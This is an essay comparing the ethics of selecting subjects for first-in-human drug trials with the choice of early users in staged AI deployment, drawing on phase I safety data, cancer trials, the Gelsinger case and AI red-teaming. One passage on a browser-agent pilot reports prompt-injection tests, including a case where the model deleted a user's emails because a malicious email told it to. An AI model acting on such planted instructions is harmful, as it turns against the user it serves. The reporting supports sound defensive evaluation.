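# Who should use new AI systems first: what the ethics of first-in-human drug trials can teach

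## How first-in-human trials choose their subjects, and what compares to them in AI

A first-in-human trial is the first study in which researchers give a new drug or treatment to people. Physicians, philosophers and regulators have argued for decades about who those people should be. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice with some of the same features, because they seldom release a new system to everybody at once. Employees try it first, then paid testers, then selected customers, so some people use a new capability before anyone knows how it behaves in ordinary use. Few authors have compared the two choices in any detail, and the comparison is inexact in places. But people in medicine have had to write down their reasons for choosing subjects, and enough of those reasons seem to apply to AI to make the comparison worth testing.

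### What a first trial is for

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), researchers run first-in-human trials to study how a drug acts in the human body, how safe and tolerable it is, and how well its effects in animals and in the laboratory predict its effects in people. They are mostly not testing whether the drug works. They hope to find a range of safe doses for later trials to use.

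First-in-human trials belong to phase I, the earliest stage of testing in humans. *Phases of an investigation*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, puts the usual size of phase I at 20 to 80 subjects. Researchers don't look properly at effectiveness until phase II, which has up to several hundred patients. Phase III may have up to several thousand. Every first-in-human trial is a phase I trial, but a company that has already given its drug to people may run another phase I study, for example to see how the body breaks the drug down.

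The first doses are low, usually too low to treat anything. Healthy volunteers, who don't have the target disease and usually take part for pay, cannot benefit medically. Patients might, but their chances seem poor. *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?*, a 2025 review by van Kempen, de Vries and colleagues from Leiden University Medical Center, reports that most of these trials demonstrate neither safety nor efficacy, and that there is little scientific evidence that they benefit participants therapeutically. Investigators can design a trial to make benefit more likely, for instance by raising the dose faster, but their intention to help subjects is not evidence that they have helped them. Patients may still believe that researchers designed the study to help them, a mistake that ethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

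With an ordinary treatment, a reviewer can ask whether the likely benefits to a person justify the risks to that person. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) places phase I safety research among the studies that offer the subject no such benefit. The reviewer then has to decide whether knowledge for society justifies risk to a few individuals, and the paper concedes that there is no settled method for deciding this. It also does not count payment as a benefit, because a sponsor could then justify even the riskiest study by paying more.

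### The safeguards, in order

Because the subjects gain so little, the rules around them are strict and apply in a fairly fixed order. *A first-in-human phase 1 study of cavrotolimod* describes one example, a small British trial of a drug that stimulates the immune system.

Researchers test a drug in animals before they give it to people. The species has to be relevant, because if the drug's target is missing in monkeys, or works differently in them, a clean result in monkeys is little evidence that the drug is safe for people. Researchers calculate a starting dose from the animal and laboratory results, then reduce it to allow for the novelty of the substance and for doubts about the animal model. The cavrotolimod investigators started at 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, a cautious margin below the level at which monkeys showed no adverse events. They also considered how healthy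 people had reacted to a similar drug.

Next the sponsor writes a protocol, which sets out what the investigators will do. The European Medicines Agency expects it to state the criteria for each increase in dose, the largest permitted increase, the maximum number of groups and the maximum exposure. Exceeding those limits requires a formal amendment. This helps because people make the hard decisions before they have an unfinished trial to protect.

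A research ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) must approve the study before it starts. Emanuel and colleagues explain that investigators want to protect their subjects but also want to finish quickly, keep their funding and advance their careers, and that these wishes can distort the judgement of well-meaning people. The committee's members should therefore have no tie to the research and have the authority to change or end the study. Both an ethics committee and the UK medicines regulator approved the cavrotolimod trial.

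Investigators ask for informed consent only after this. Informed consent is a voluntary agreement from someone who understands the study's purpose, its risks and the alternatives to joining. Consent does not make up for a bad study design. Emanuel and colleagues hold that it is never sufficient for ethical research, though outsiders often assume it is, and that in a few cases, such as some emergency research on unconscious patients, it is not even necessary.

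Investigators give the drug to small groups, one after another. The European Medicines Agency's default is sentinel dosing, in which one subject in a group receives the drug before the others. If nothing alarming happens, the rest of the group receives it, and investigators review the results before giving a new group a higher dose (dose escalation). The cavrotolimod trial had four groups of four people, at 5, 10, 12.5 and 18.8 micrograms per kilogram. The agency also wants investigators to keep reviewing earlier groups, because a decision based on the first 48 hours would miss a reaction on the seventh day.

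Stopping rules are the last safeguard. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after a single serious adverse event (a harmful occurrence during the study, whatever its cause) that the drug may have caused. It should also stop if two members of the same group have severe reactions, even if those reactions don't count as serious. The threshold is deliberately low, and investigators can apply it only because they know who every subject is and are observing each one.

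### Fair subject selection

Emanuel and colleagues have a separate requirement for choosing subjects, fair subject selection. The core requirement is that investigators choose which groups to recruit based on the study's scientific goals, not on vulnerability or privilege. Vulnerability here means being more likely to be harmed or wronged because of one's condition, group or situation. Emanuel and colleagues were responding to a real practice in which investigators had sometimes enrolled people in risky studies because they were convenient or could not easily protect themselves, when others would have served the science equally well.

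The requirement also lets investigators exclude a group only if they have a good scientific reason or the group is especially susceptible to harm. Among scientifically suitable people, they should exclude those at substantially higher risk. Groups that bear the burdens of research should be in a position to enjoy its results, and those who stand to benefit should bear some of the burdens. Subjects whom the science needs anyway, such as healthy controls, are an exception.

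Each of these demands is hard to object to on its own, but together they conflict. In *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, MacKay and Saylor give the example of pregnant women. Researchers have excluded them from trials in the name of fairness, as a vulnerable group. Other scholars want to include them, also in the name of fairness, because otherwise nobody learns which treatments are safe for them. MacKay and Saylor argue that fair subject selection is really four principles. Fair inclusion requires that the results hold for the different groups in society that need them. Fair burden sharing applies to studies that are likely to leave subjects worse off, and fair opportunity to studies that are likely to benefit them. The fourth principle is a fair distribution of risks to third parties, such as the people whom a subject in an infectious-disease study might infect.

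The fourth part hardly matters for an ordinary pill, because the harm mostly stays with the person who took it, but it matters a great deal for AI.

### What the Leiden review counted

Van Kempen and colleagues tried to collect every reason in the literature for or against including a particular group in a first-in-human trial. Their searches returned 2,602 publications and 204 books. After screening these and following up references, they kept 80 publications, in which they found 181 reasons. They grouped the reasons by six types of possible subjects: healthy volunteers, patients in general, patients with less advanced disease, patients with more advanced disease, vulnerable populations, and diverse groups. They also grouped them by six moral themes: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), scientific value, efficiency, respect for persons, and justice.

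These numbers show how many publications mention each reason. They don't measure how good the reason is, and a publication could be included for giving just one reason in passing. The reviewers call their work "descriptive rather than normative" and leave readers to weigh the reasons. The same theme often supports both sides. For example, healthy volunteers give cleaner data because no other illness or medicine affects the results, but those data may not apply to the patients who will eventually take the drug. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the drug.

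The reviewers criticize the general standard of argument. Many authors state a reason without explaining it (one publication rules out a group "for medical reasons" and doesn't elaborate), and few name the moral theory they rely on. Many also assume that subjects will benefit, which is probably the most damaging mistake. If first trials rarely help the people in them, then any argument for choosing the group with the most to gain relies on a benefit that usually doesn't occur.

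### Staged deployment and its three senses

The closest thing in AI to this kind of caution is staged deployment, which means releasing a system in stages, each to a larger group or with more powers. Many writers recommend it, but they use the term for at least three different practices.

One comparable practice in AI is to release a weaker model first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with a language model called GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) in February, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, later. OpenAI feared misuse of the larger models and used what it learned from the smaller ones to decide how to release them.

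Another approach is to let fewer people use the finished model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected set of deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. It also recommends keeping the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can correct or withdraw it if problems appear. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) would give trusted parties access first, through private betas or pilots, and adds that a developer must be willing not to release the model at all. OpenAI limited access in this way when it launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported that the launch began with a "small group of trusted partners", and ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity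 review* (2026) traced the restriction to a request from the US administration.

The remaining practice is to give users the model but limit what they can do with it. The developer might hold back the tools that let it act on a computer, the option of training it further, or its weights, the file of parameters that lets people run a model on their own machines. This kind of staging can fail abruptly. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

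These comparisons with drug trials are inferences. Granting fewer powers looks most like giving a low dose. Limiting the users looks like starting with a small group, but differs greatly in that trusted partners usually get the model at full strength, while the first subjects in a drug trial should not get a full dose. Releasing a weaker model first fits worst. The smallest GPT-2 had about a twelfth of the parameters of the largest, and OpenAI staggered the release precisely because larger models tend to perform better. A clean record for the small model is a bit like a clean record for a chemically related compound, which is useful evidence but can't establish that the drug itself is safe.

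First-in-human trials and staged AI deployment also differ in purpose. The safeguards of a first-in-human trial exist mainly to protect the subjects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes the time between stages as time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends staging to give society longer to adapt. On these accounts, staged deployment aims at least as much to protect people other than the early users, sometimes from those users.

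### Who meets a new system first

New AI systems usually go first to the developer's staff, then to contractors and outside testers, partner organisations, customers in a preview, and finally everyone. All the groups before the last are early users. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists silent shadow trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as steps before broad deployment. In a silent shadow trial, the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Drug researchers can't do the same, because testing a drug in humans requires someone to take it.

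For most releases, the developer chooses the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, partly to reveal a wider range of uses, and partly because testers picked by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Such a board would resemble an ethics committee, but its main job would be to choose the early users, whereas an ethics committee can stop the study.

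Whoever draws up the list needs some view of who belongs at the top of it. Four answers have serious arguments behind them:

1. Resilient, informed volunteers should go first, because they understand the risk and can best withstand a bad outcome.
2. Those with most to gain should go first, because they alone get something in return for the risk.
3. Vetted institutions should go first, because they have the staff and the controls to notice a failure and contain it.
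4. The general public should have access early, because a hand-picked group will miss what ordinary use brings out and because society needs time to adapt.

Arguments about who should go first conflict over consent and vulnerability. A volunteer can consent in person, but a hospital can hardly consent for all its patients. Selecting resilient subjects excludes the sick and the desperate, who often have the most to gain. A small group of experts is easy to watch but may reveal little about how a teenager or a fraudster will use the system. Ease of monitoring therefore favors vetted institutions, while the need to learn about wider use favors the public. A trial or a deployment may also harm bystanders who take no part in it. Choosing resilient volunteers does not protect someone whose bank account an early user empties with the help of a new model.

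## The case for starting with resilient, informed volunteers

Healthy people are the first to take most new drugs. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, which makes the case for this practice, names one traditional exception: cancer drugs that damage genetic material.

Before a first trial, nobody knows what the drug will do to people, so it makes sense to begin with the people best able to withstand harm. Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials*, point out that healthy people usually tolerate an unforeseen reaction better than people who are already ill. A drug that strains the liver for a week may only inconvenience someone with a healthy liver but be disastrous for someone whose liver is failing. Starting with healthy people also spares patients a dose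 that is probably too low to help them and, in some trials, having to give up a treatment that works.

Healthy volunteers also give clearer results. Nine of the publications that van Kempen and colleagues reviewed cite better data as a reason to prefer healthy volunteers, which makes it the most common argument for using them. Investigators can take blood more often from healthy people and keep them in the clinic all day, which helps with both safety and research.

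Healthy people can also refuse more easily, because they lose nothing medically by saying no. A patient who has run out of treatments may be desperate enough to discount warnings. Ease of refusal is probably the best of the three reasons, since it depends least on the drug.

The review found more publications that support the main objections. Fifteen say that healthy volunteers could face disproportionate risk, twelve that they get no health benefit to compensate for it, and twelve that results from healthy bodies may not apply to patients. The objection about benefit is weaker than the number of publications suggests, because patients in first trials rarely seem to benefit either. The objection about applying results to patients is serious for some drugs, such as those whose target exists only in people with the disease. The objection about risk depends partly on how large the risk is, which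 researchers have measured.

### How dangerous phase I trials are

The largest study of the question appeared in the *BMJ* in 2015. Its lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, also co-wrote the ethical framework that requires fair subject selection. According to Penn Today, his university's news service, the researchers pooled 394 phase I trials of non-cancer drugs that Pfizer ran at its own sites in Belgium, Singapore and the United States between 2004 and 2011. Of the 11,028 healthy participants, 34 (0.31%) had a serious adverse event, meaning roughly one that killed, threatened life, disabled or required a hospital stay. The researchers attributed 11 of these events to the drug, seven to study procedures such as tests, and 16 to neither. No volunteer died or suffered lasting disability because of an experimental drug.

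About 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache or drowsiness. The researchers classed 85% of all events as mild.

These figures are good evidence that the typical phase I trial is safe, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if each participant's risk were independent, zero deaths among 11,028 participants would be compatible with a true death rate as high as about 1 in 3,700. The risks aren't independent, because everyone in a trial takes the same drug and a bad one can injure a whole group at once. Pfizer's dedicated sites may also have been better run than most, and the study covered phase I trials in general, not only first-in-human ones. So the charge of disproportionate risk looks wrong for the average trial but could still be right for an unusually novel drug.

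The 11,028 participants in the study were only 4,620 different people, who joined an average of about 2.4 trials each, even counting only one company's sites.

### Who volunteers, and for what pay

People return to these trials mostly for the money, and some live on it. Fisher and Walker (2019), in *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, report that American trials usually pay $100 to $300 a day, often for days or weeks of confinement in a clinic. *Phase I trial compensation* reports that a volunteer can earn from a few hundred dollars to more than $10,000, depending mainly on the trial's length.

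Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019), in *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, interviewed 178 healthy volunteers at seven American clinics in 2013. Almost three quarters were men, and 68% belonged to ethnic or racial minorities. About 46% had household incomes below $25,000 a year, and only a quarter had full-time work or their own business. It was the first trial for 21%, but just over half had been in at least five, and the most experienced reported as many as 200.

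The interviews give some support to the claim that healthy people can refuse. Volunteers compared trials and turned some down. One man who had been in about seventy trials would not take any drug that acted on the nervous system. Others preferred trials of generic copies of approved drugs. For first-in-human trials, one woman wanted to be in the first group because it gets the lowest dose, while one man wanted to be in the second or third because somebody else would already have taken the drug. Both preferences are sensible, which suggests that these volunteers were thinking about risk and not only about the fee.

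But the researchers interviewed only people who had enrolled, so those who refuse every trial are missing. Being able to turn down one trial is also different from being able to do without trials. Fisher and Walker report that some volunteers consider a study's risks unacceptable and join anyway because the money is too good. They use the term "structural coercion" for this. Nobody threatens the volunteer, but insecure work, discrimination by employers, a prison record or a lack of immigration papers can leave few other ways to earn. (Whether consent under such pressure is valid is a separate question.)

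Critics sometimes say that phase I testing has created a research underclass, and Fisher and Walker make much the same charge. Minorities are over-represented in trials that cannot help them medically, and many volunteers lack the health insurance that would get them the drug later. *Healthy volunteers in US phase I clinical trials* adds that the same groups are often under-represented in later trials, where a subject might benefit. That conflicts directly with the principle that groups who bear the burdens of research should be able to benefit from its results.

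Paying volunteers less, so that money tempts nobody into a trial they would otherwise refuse, seems mistaken. A lower fee doesn't make anyone less poor, and people with few alternatives may enrol anyway and earn less. Rein-Hedin and colleagues cite the argument that paying too little may be a greater worry than paying too much. Some volunteers go further and regard the concern about excessive pay as a fiction that saves drug companies money.

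Using healthy volunteers also does not inevitably create an underclass. Rein-Hedin and colleagues surveyed 135 healthy volunteers in Sweden. Incomes were low, with 58% earning less than 20,000 kronor a month, but more than a third were students. Only 9% were unemployed, migrants were not over-represented, and half had just finished their first trial. The high satisfaction the survey found deserves some caution, because the company that ran the clinics also ran the survey and could not reach people who had dropped out and not returned. These limitations cast less doubt on the demographic figures, which suggest that much of the American pattern comes from American conditions.

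Fair pay addresses the objection that volunteers earn too little for what they do, but it doesn't shift the burden to different people. It can also weaken the case for healthy volunteers, because someone who needs the fee has a reason to hide an illness or participation in an overlapping trial. A volunteer with a hidden illness is less resilient and less informative than the investigators believe. Van Kempen and colleagues found four publications that raise concerns about the added danger to volunteers who conceal these facts, and three that raise concerns about the quality of the data.

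### Resilience in a browser pilot

Applying this model to AI requires deciding what makes a user resilient. Good health helps a volunteer withstand harm from almost any drug. For someone using a new AI system, the nearest equivalent is probably having little at stake or being able to recover losses, along with enough technical knowledge to notice when something has gone wrong.

A pilot by the AI company Anthropic in August 2025 came fairly close to starting with resilient, informed volunteers. Claude for Chrome was a browser extension that let the company's model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), Anthropic admitted 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. These users paid $100 or $200 a month for the plan, whereas Phase I volunteers are paid to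 take part. The price may select for financially comfortable and technically keen users, but it is a rough way to find people who can withstand a loss.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking because a malicious email said this was necessary for security. The company tried 123 such attacks across 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded without safeguards. Safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2% when Claude was acting autonomously.

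That figure was public when Anthropic launched the pilot. Anthropic barred Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, let users decide which other sites Claude could visit, and had Claude ask before it published content, made purchases or shared personal data. Anthropic involved outsiders because internal testing could not reproduce how people browse or how malicious content appears in practice.

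The 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that worked in a test, whereas the 0.31% from the Pfizer trials is the rate of events that happened to people, so the two shouldn't be compared. A user who never encounters an attack isn't harmed by the 11.2% success rate. For a proper comparison, Anthropic would have to publish how many pilot users lost data or money, but the rates it used to describe its progress are all test results.

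Those results improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it reported tests with a new attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against that model with improved safeguards, and 7.6% with the old ones. The test had changed, so the 1.4% can't be compared directly with the earlier 11.2%. The company called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk", and opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The extension reached every paid plan on 18 December 2025, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, less than four months after the pilot began.

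Anthropic's current guidance, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, puts the rate below 0.08% on internal tests. Claude may now visit financial sites with the user's permission, though Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. So the system now has more users and can do more, somewhat as in dose escalation.

The same guidance recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health care or government accounts. Volunteers in a drug trial have to risk their own bodies, but a software developer can help almost any user to have less at stake, which makes it less important to find people who are already resilient. This protection depends on users following the advice, and Anthropic holds them responsible for whatever Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

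### Employees, red-teamers and data workers

Many people work with a new model as part of their job before any pilot customer uses it. Some are red-teamers, who attack a system to find out how it can be made to misbehave. Others label data or moderate content. Staff look like good first subjects in several respects. They understand the technology, can report problems to the people who built it, and are paid a salary.

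It is less clear that employees can refuse. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees "may not be in a position to refuse a red-teaming request", and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. All four work at Microsoft Research, but they present this as an observation, not a survey result, so it doesn't measure how often staff feel pressed. In medicine, Van Kempen and colleagues found a publication that lists hierarchical relationships as one way healthy volunteers become open to exploitation. Employees who decline a manager's request may lose the manager's goodwill, a risk that strangers don't face when they turn down a drug trial and its fee. A real right to refuse would probably require somebody outside the manager's chain of command to handle refusals.

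Students can also find it hard to refuse their teachers. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes an exercise in which students tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The organisers told the students before recruitment, and again at the start, that they could drop out at any time without consequences. They also told the faculty supervisors that students were free to leave, which was sensible because the supervisors were the people most able to penalise them.

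Part of the harm these workers would be refusing comes from what they see. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 content moderators in several countries and 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers and technical support staff. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the threshold for depression. Clinical interviews in the American sample found a current mood disorder about eight times as often among moderators as in the comparison group. That ratio is very uncertain because the sample was small, and the study's design can't prove that the work caused the illness. The data labellers were in the healthier group, though, and "data work" covers jobs with very different risks, depending on what the data are.

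In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers face a strain that moderators don't, because they play abusers or extremists to draw harmful material out of a model. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. To support their argument, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real.

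The direct evidence is thin. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers for *AURA*, one of the main studies behind these reports, but only nine of them did any red-teaming. In an Anthropic study that Pendse and colleagues cite, red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. It seems safe to say that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many. Gillespie and colleagues note that organisers can't settle the matter by pointing out that nobody used the on-call therapist, because people may need help and not ask for it. Phase I investigators avoid this mistake by checking every volunteer, whether or not anyone complains.

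Screening for resilience is possible here as well. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, wanted graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities to test chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. They warned applicants about offensive content, gave them a trauma questionnaire and excluded seven whose answers suggested that the task might re-traumatise them. The 20 people they chose received $38 for a session of two hours or a little more. Participants reported stress and some darker thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency. Kim and colleagues needed people whom the prejudice had hurt, because they were the likeliest to recognise its subtler forms, and they still had to turn away those whom it had hurt most. A developer who selected only for toughness would lose the first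 kind of tester along with the second. (How much any small group can miss is a larger question.)

Screening also cannot fix a bad workplace. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture, and concluded that the amount of exposure alone does not explain the risk. An employer who picks resilient people and then gives them unlimited quotas has adopted the screening used in healthy-volunteer trials but not the monitoring or the stopping rules.

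### The Sora testers

Some early testers have received almost no pay. On 26 November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, protested by letting the public use it. As Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, they said in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" that OpenAI had invited them as testers and creative partners, then used them to advertise Sora as a tool for artists. According to the group, hundreds of artists had found errors and given feedback without fair compensation, in return for a chance to have their films chosen for a showcase (The Decoder, 2024). OpenAI also wanted to approve their videos before they posted them.

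OpenAI shut off access the same day. Its spokesperson replied that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool, and that the company supported artists through grants and events.

That reply would be a good answer to a charge of compulsion, but the artists were complaining mainly about unpaid work and publicity. A person can volunteer freely and still get a bad deal. The dispute resembles the one over phase I fees, except that the artists' pay was too low to raise much concern about undue temptation. Unpaid testing probably also changes who takes part, because people who need the money can't give many hours to it. The American drug trials draw heavily on the poor, while a programme like Sora's is more likely to leave them out.

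## The case for starting with those who have most to gain

Unlike a healthy volunteer, a patient has the disease the drug targets and so has at least some chance of benefiting. The argument for starting with patients is stronger when they have run out of treatments, because they aren't giving up something better to join the trial. A risk of liver failure that would be hard to justify in a healthy student may be acceptable in someone who will otherwise die within months.

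Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) note in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* that phase I cancer trials have usually enrolled people with advanced disease and no standard treatment left to try. In *Bioethics of somatic gene therapy*, Buedo, Bianchini and colleagues (2023) reviewed 217 publications on the ethics of gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. They found 13 that would accept subjects with a life-threatening disease and no alternative. One publication objected that end-stage disease does not justify exposing people to greater risks.

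### Most to gain or least to lose

Having a lot to gain is different from having little to lose, but people who argue for starting with patients often conflate the two. In the Leiden review, van Kempen and colleagues found 21 publications saying that patients with more advanced disease have the least to lose. Only one said they have the most to gain, and 11 said they have less to gain, for example because they may be too ill to respond. Thirteen publications mention possible benefits to patients whose disease is less advanced. So if a drug works, the people with most to gain may well be moderately ill people who still have other options, rather than the patients with advanced disease whom the "least to lose" argument favors.

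It is also easy to exaggerate how little very sick patients have to lose. Somebody with six months to live can lose three of those months, or spend them in hospital waiting rooms. Four publications in the review warn that such patients can still suffer serious losses, and one notes that joining a first trial may disqualify a patient from a later, more promising one. Riva and Petrini (2019), in *A few ethical issues in translational research for gene and cell therapy*, accept that many early trials of these therapies enrol patients who have exhausted their options, but deny that a lack of alternatives justifies every risk.

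Seven publications appeal to justice instead. A first trial may be a patient's last chance at something that could help, so withholding it seems unfair. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the treatment is to help.

### What patients get from phase I cancer trials

Two large reviews give figures for trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) covered adult cancers in general. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) left out blood cancers. In both, a "response" means the cancer shrank or disappeared by standard criteria.

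| | Horstmann and colleagues | Chihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1991–2002 | 2000–2019 |
| Trials | 460 | 465 |
| Participants | 11,935 | 13,847 |
| Response, all trials | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Response, single-drug trials | 4.4% (experimental chemotherapy only) | 3.5% |
| Deaths from treatment | 0.49% | 0.7% |

The overall response rates probably overstate how well the new drugs work. Nearly half of the trials in the earlier review included at least one cancer drug that regulators had already approved, and the response rate in those trials was 17.8%. The approved drugs may have produced many of those responses. For a patient who takes a new drug by itself, the single-drug figures, which are around 4%, are more relevant. Even those may not describe first-in-human trials well, because, as Chihara and colleagues acknowledge, their data include too few such trials.

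The response rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–2005 to 18.0% in 2013–2019, while the rate of treatment-related deaths did not change significantly. Chihara and colleagues also cite company-sponsored first-in-human trials in which targeted drugs produced remarkable responses in patients with the right genetic markers. Response rates improved for melanoma and for bladder, breast and kidney cancer, but stayed low for pancreatic and colon cancer. The patient model is therefore much more convincing for some patients than for others, even within phase I oncology.

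In the later review, investigators attributed 93 deaths to the treatment, or about one for every 150 participants. Pfizer's trials in healthy people had no such deaths. Cancer drugs are more toxic and cancer patients are much sicker, so the comparison is unfair to cancer researchers, but it gives a sense of how much more risk the patient model allows. The sickest patients may also face the most danger. Those with low levels of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness, were about two and a half times as likely to die from the treatment, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

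It's also debatable whether a response is a benefit. Heynemann and colleagues point out that a smaller tumour on a scan may not mean a longer or better life. But a tumour that stops growing doesn't count as a response, even though this can matter a lot to a patient if it delays symptoms. Another way to measure benefit is to count how many of the drugs prove useful. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* followed 120 cancer drugs and found that 13 won US approval within eight years. Only four of those 13 were rated as having intermediate or substantial value on a standard scale.

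Better drugs would improve these odds, but researchers can do only so much for subjects while still learning what they need to know. In the traditional design for cancer trials, investigators raise the dose with each new group of three patients until harmful effects appear. Kimmelman (2012) argues in *A theoretical framework for early human studies* that such studies are partly meant to find the boundaries within which a treatment works. To find them, researchers must give some people too little of the drug and others too much. He concludes that therapeutic value can't justify the risks of phase I trials. This seems right about a trial as a whole, even though some of its subjects will benefit. Newer designs, which use each patient's results to re-estimate the best dose, may give fewer people useless doses but can't avoid them entirely.

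Bobier (2024), in *Risky first-in-human clinical trials on medically fragile persons*, argues that some of these trials are a bad deal for participants, that society goes ahead because it expects to gain, and that researchers should therefore pay participants fairly. Bobier sees payment as acknowledging that patients are doing something for other people, not as improving the balance of risk and benefit. On this view, a patient in a risky first trial has much the same claim to payment as a healthy volunteer, and medical need provides little special justification for enrolling the patient.

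### The choice of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known dispute about whether the sickest should go first concerns Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania on 17 September 1999, aged 18. He had ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the body can't get rid of ammonia properly. According to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), about 90% of babies with the most severe form die. Gelsinger had a milder form and had reached adulthood on a strict low-protein diet and a regimen of 50 pills.

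The trial used a modified virus to carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. The investigators could have started with dying newborns, with their parents' consent. NYU Langone Health's *Gene Therapy Research & the Case of Jesse Gelsinger* explains that they chose adults because they worried that parents of a very sick baby might not fully understand that the experiment was dangerous and would probably not help. Adults with mild disease could weigh the risks for themselves. Guinea Pig Zero, an activist journal for research subjects, traces the choice to advice Arthur Caplan, the university's bioethicist, gave in 1994. Its timeline records that a federal advisory committee approved the plan in 1995 over the objections of two experts, who thought it too risky for volunteers without symptoms.

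After Gelsinger died, critics asked whether the babies should have gone first. They had far more to gain from a cure than he did, since he could manage his disease without one. But nobody expected this phase I trial to provide a cure. The babies had the most to gain from a gene therapy that worked, but not necessarily from an early test of it, and a virus that could kill an adult might have killed them too.

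That doesn't make Gelsinger a good choice. He was too well to need the experiment, and because his body struggled to clear ammonia, he was probably less able than a healthy person to survive a bad reaction. The investigators had found people who could consent but who lacked both a patient's prospect of benefit and a healthy volunteer's resilience. Some ethicists concluded that review committees had cared too much about consent and too little about reducing harm.

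The consent was also defective, which matters because adults were chosen mainly for their ability to understand the risks. Guinea Pig Zero reports that three monkeys had died after receiving an earlier, stronger version of the virus, and that others developed severe hepatitis from the version Gelsinger would receive. The consent form he signed did not mention the monkeys' deaths, although an earlier draft had. The investigators also did not tell him that some earlier participants had shown signs of liver injury.

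Money was also at stake. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute's research and had rights to some of its discoveries. He and the university both held shares in it. This doesn't prove that money caused the omissions, and hope for a famous result could have had the same effect. WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* describes the hype at the time about gene therapy as a "cure-all". But a subject who depends on an investigator for information has good reason to want to know about the investigator's shares. The family sued, and the defendants included Wilson and Caplan, according to The Scientist's *Fixing gene therapy trials*.

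### Misconception, bad estimates and hope

The worry about the babies' parents was partly about therapeutic misconception. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz introduced the term in 1982, after interviewing people in psychiatric studies. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* retells one interview, with a college-educated woman of 25 in a trial that compared two drugs with a placebo. She could explain that the researchers would assign treatments at random, and she defined "random" correctly. But when the interviewer asked how they would choose her own medication, she said she hoped it wasn't by chance, and eventually decided that it wasn't.

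She was not unusual. In a later survey of 88 participants in psychiatric research, half believed that researchers would adjust the dose to their clinical needs, and 44% didn't realise they might get a placebo.

Other mistakes look similar but have different remedies. Suppose a cancer patient in a phase I trial thinks the investigator picked her dose to suit her. She has mistaken research for treatment, which is called the therapeutic misconception. Another patient knows that the protocol fixed his dose but believes the drug has a 70% chance of shrinking his tumour. He understands what a trial is but badly overestimates the odds, which the ethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady call therapeutic misestimation. A third patient, who knows the chance is about 4% and hopes to be in that 4%, hasn't made a mistake.

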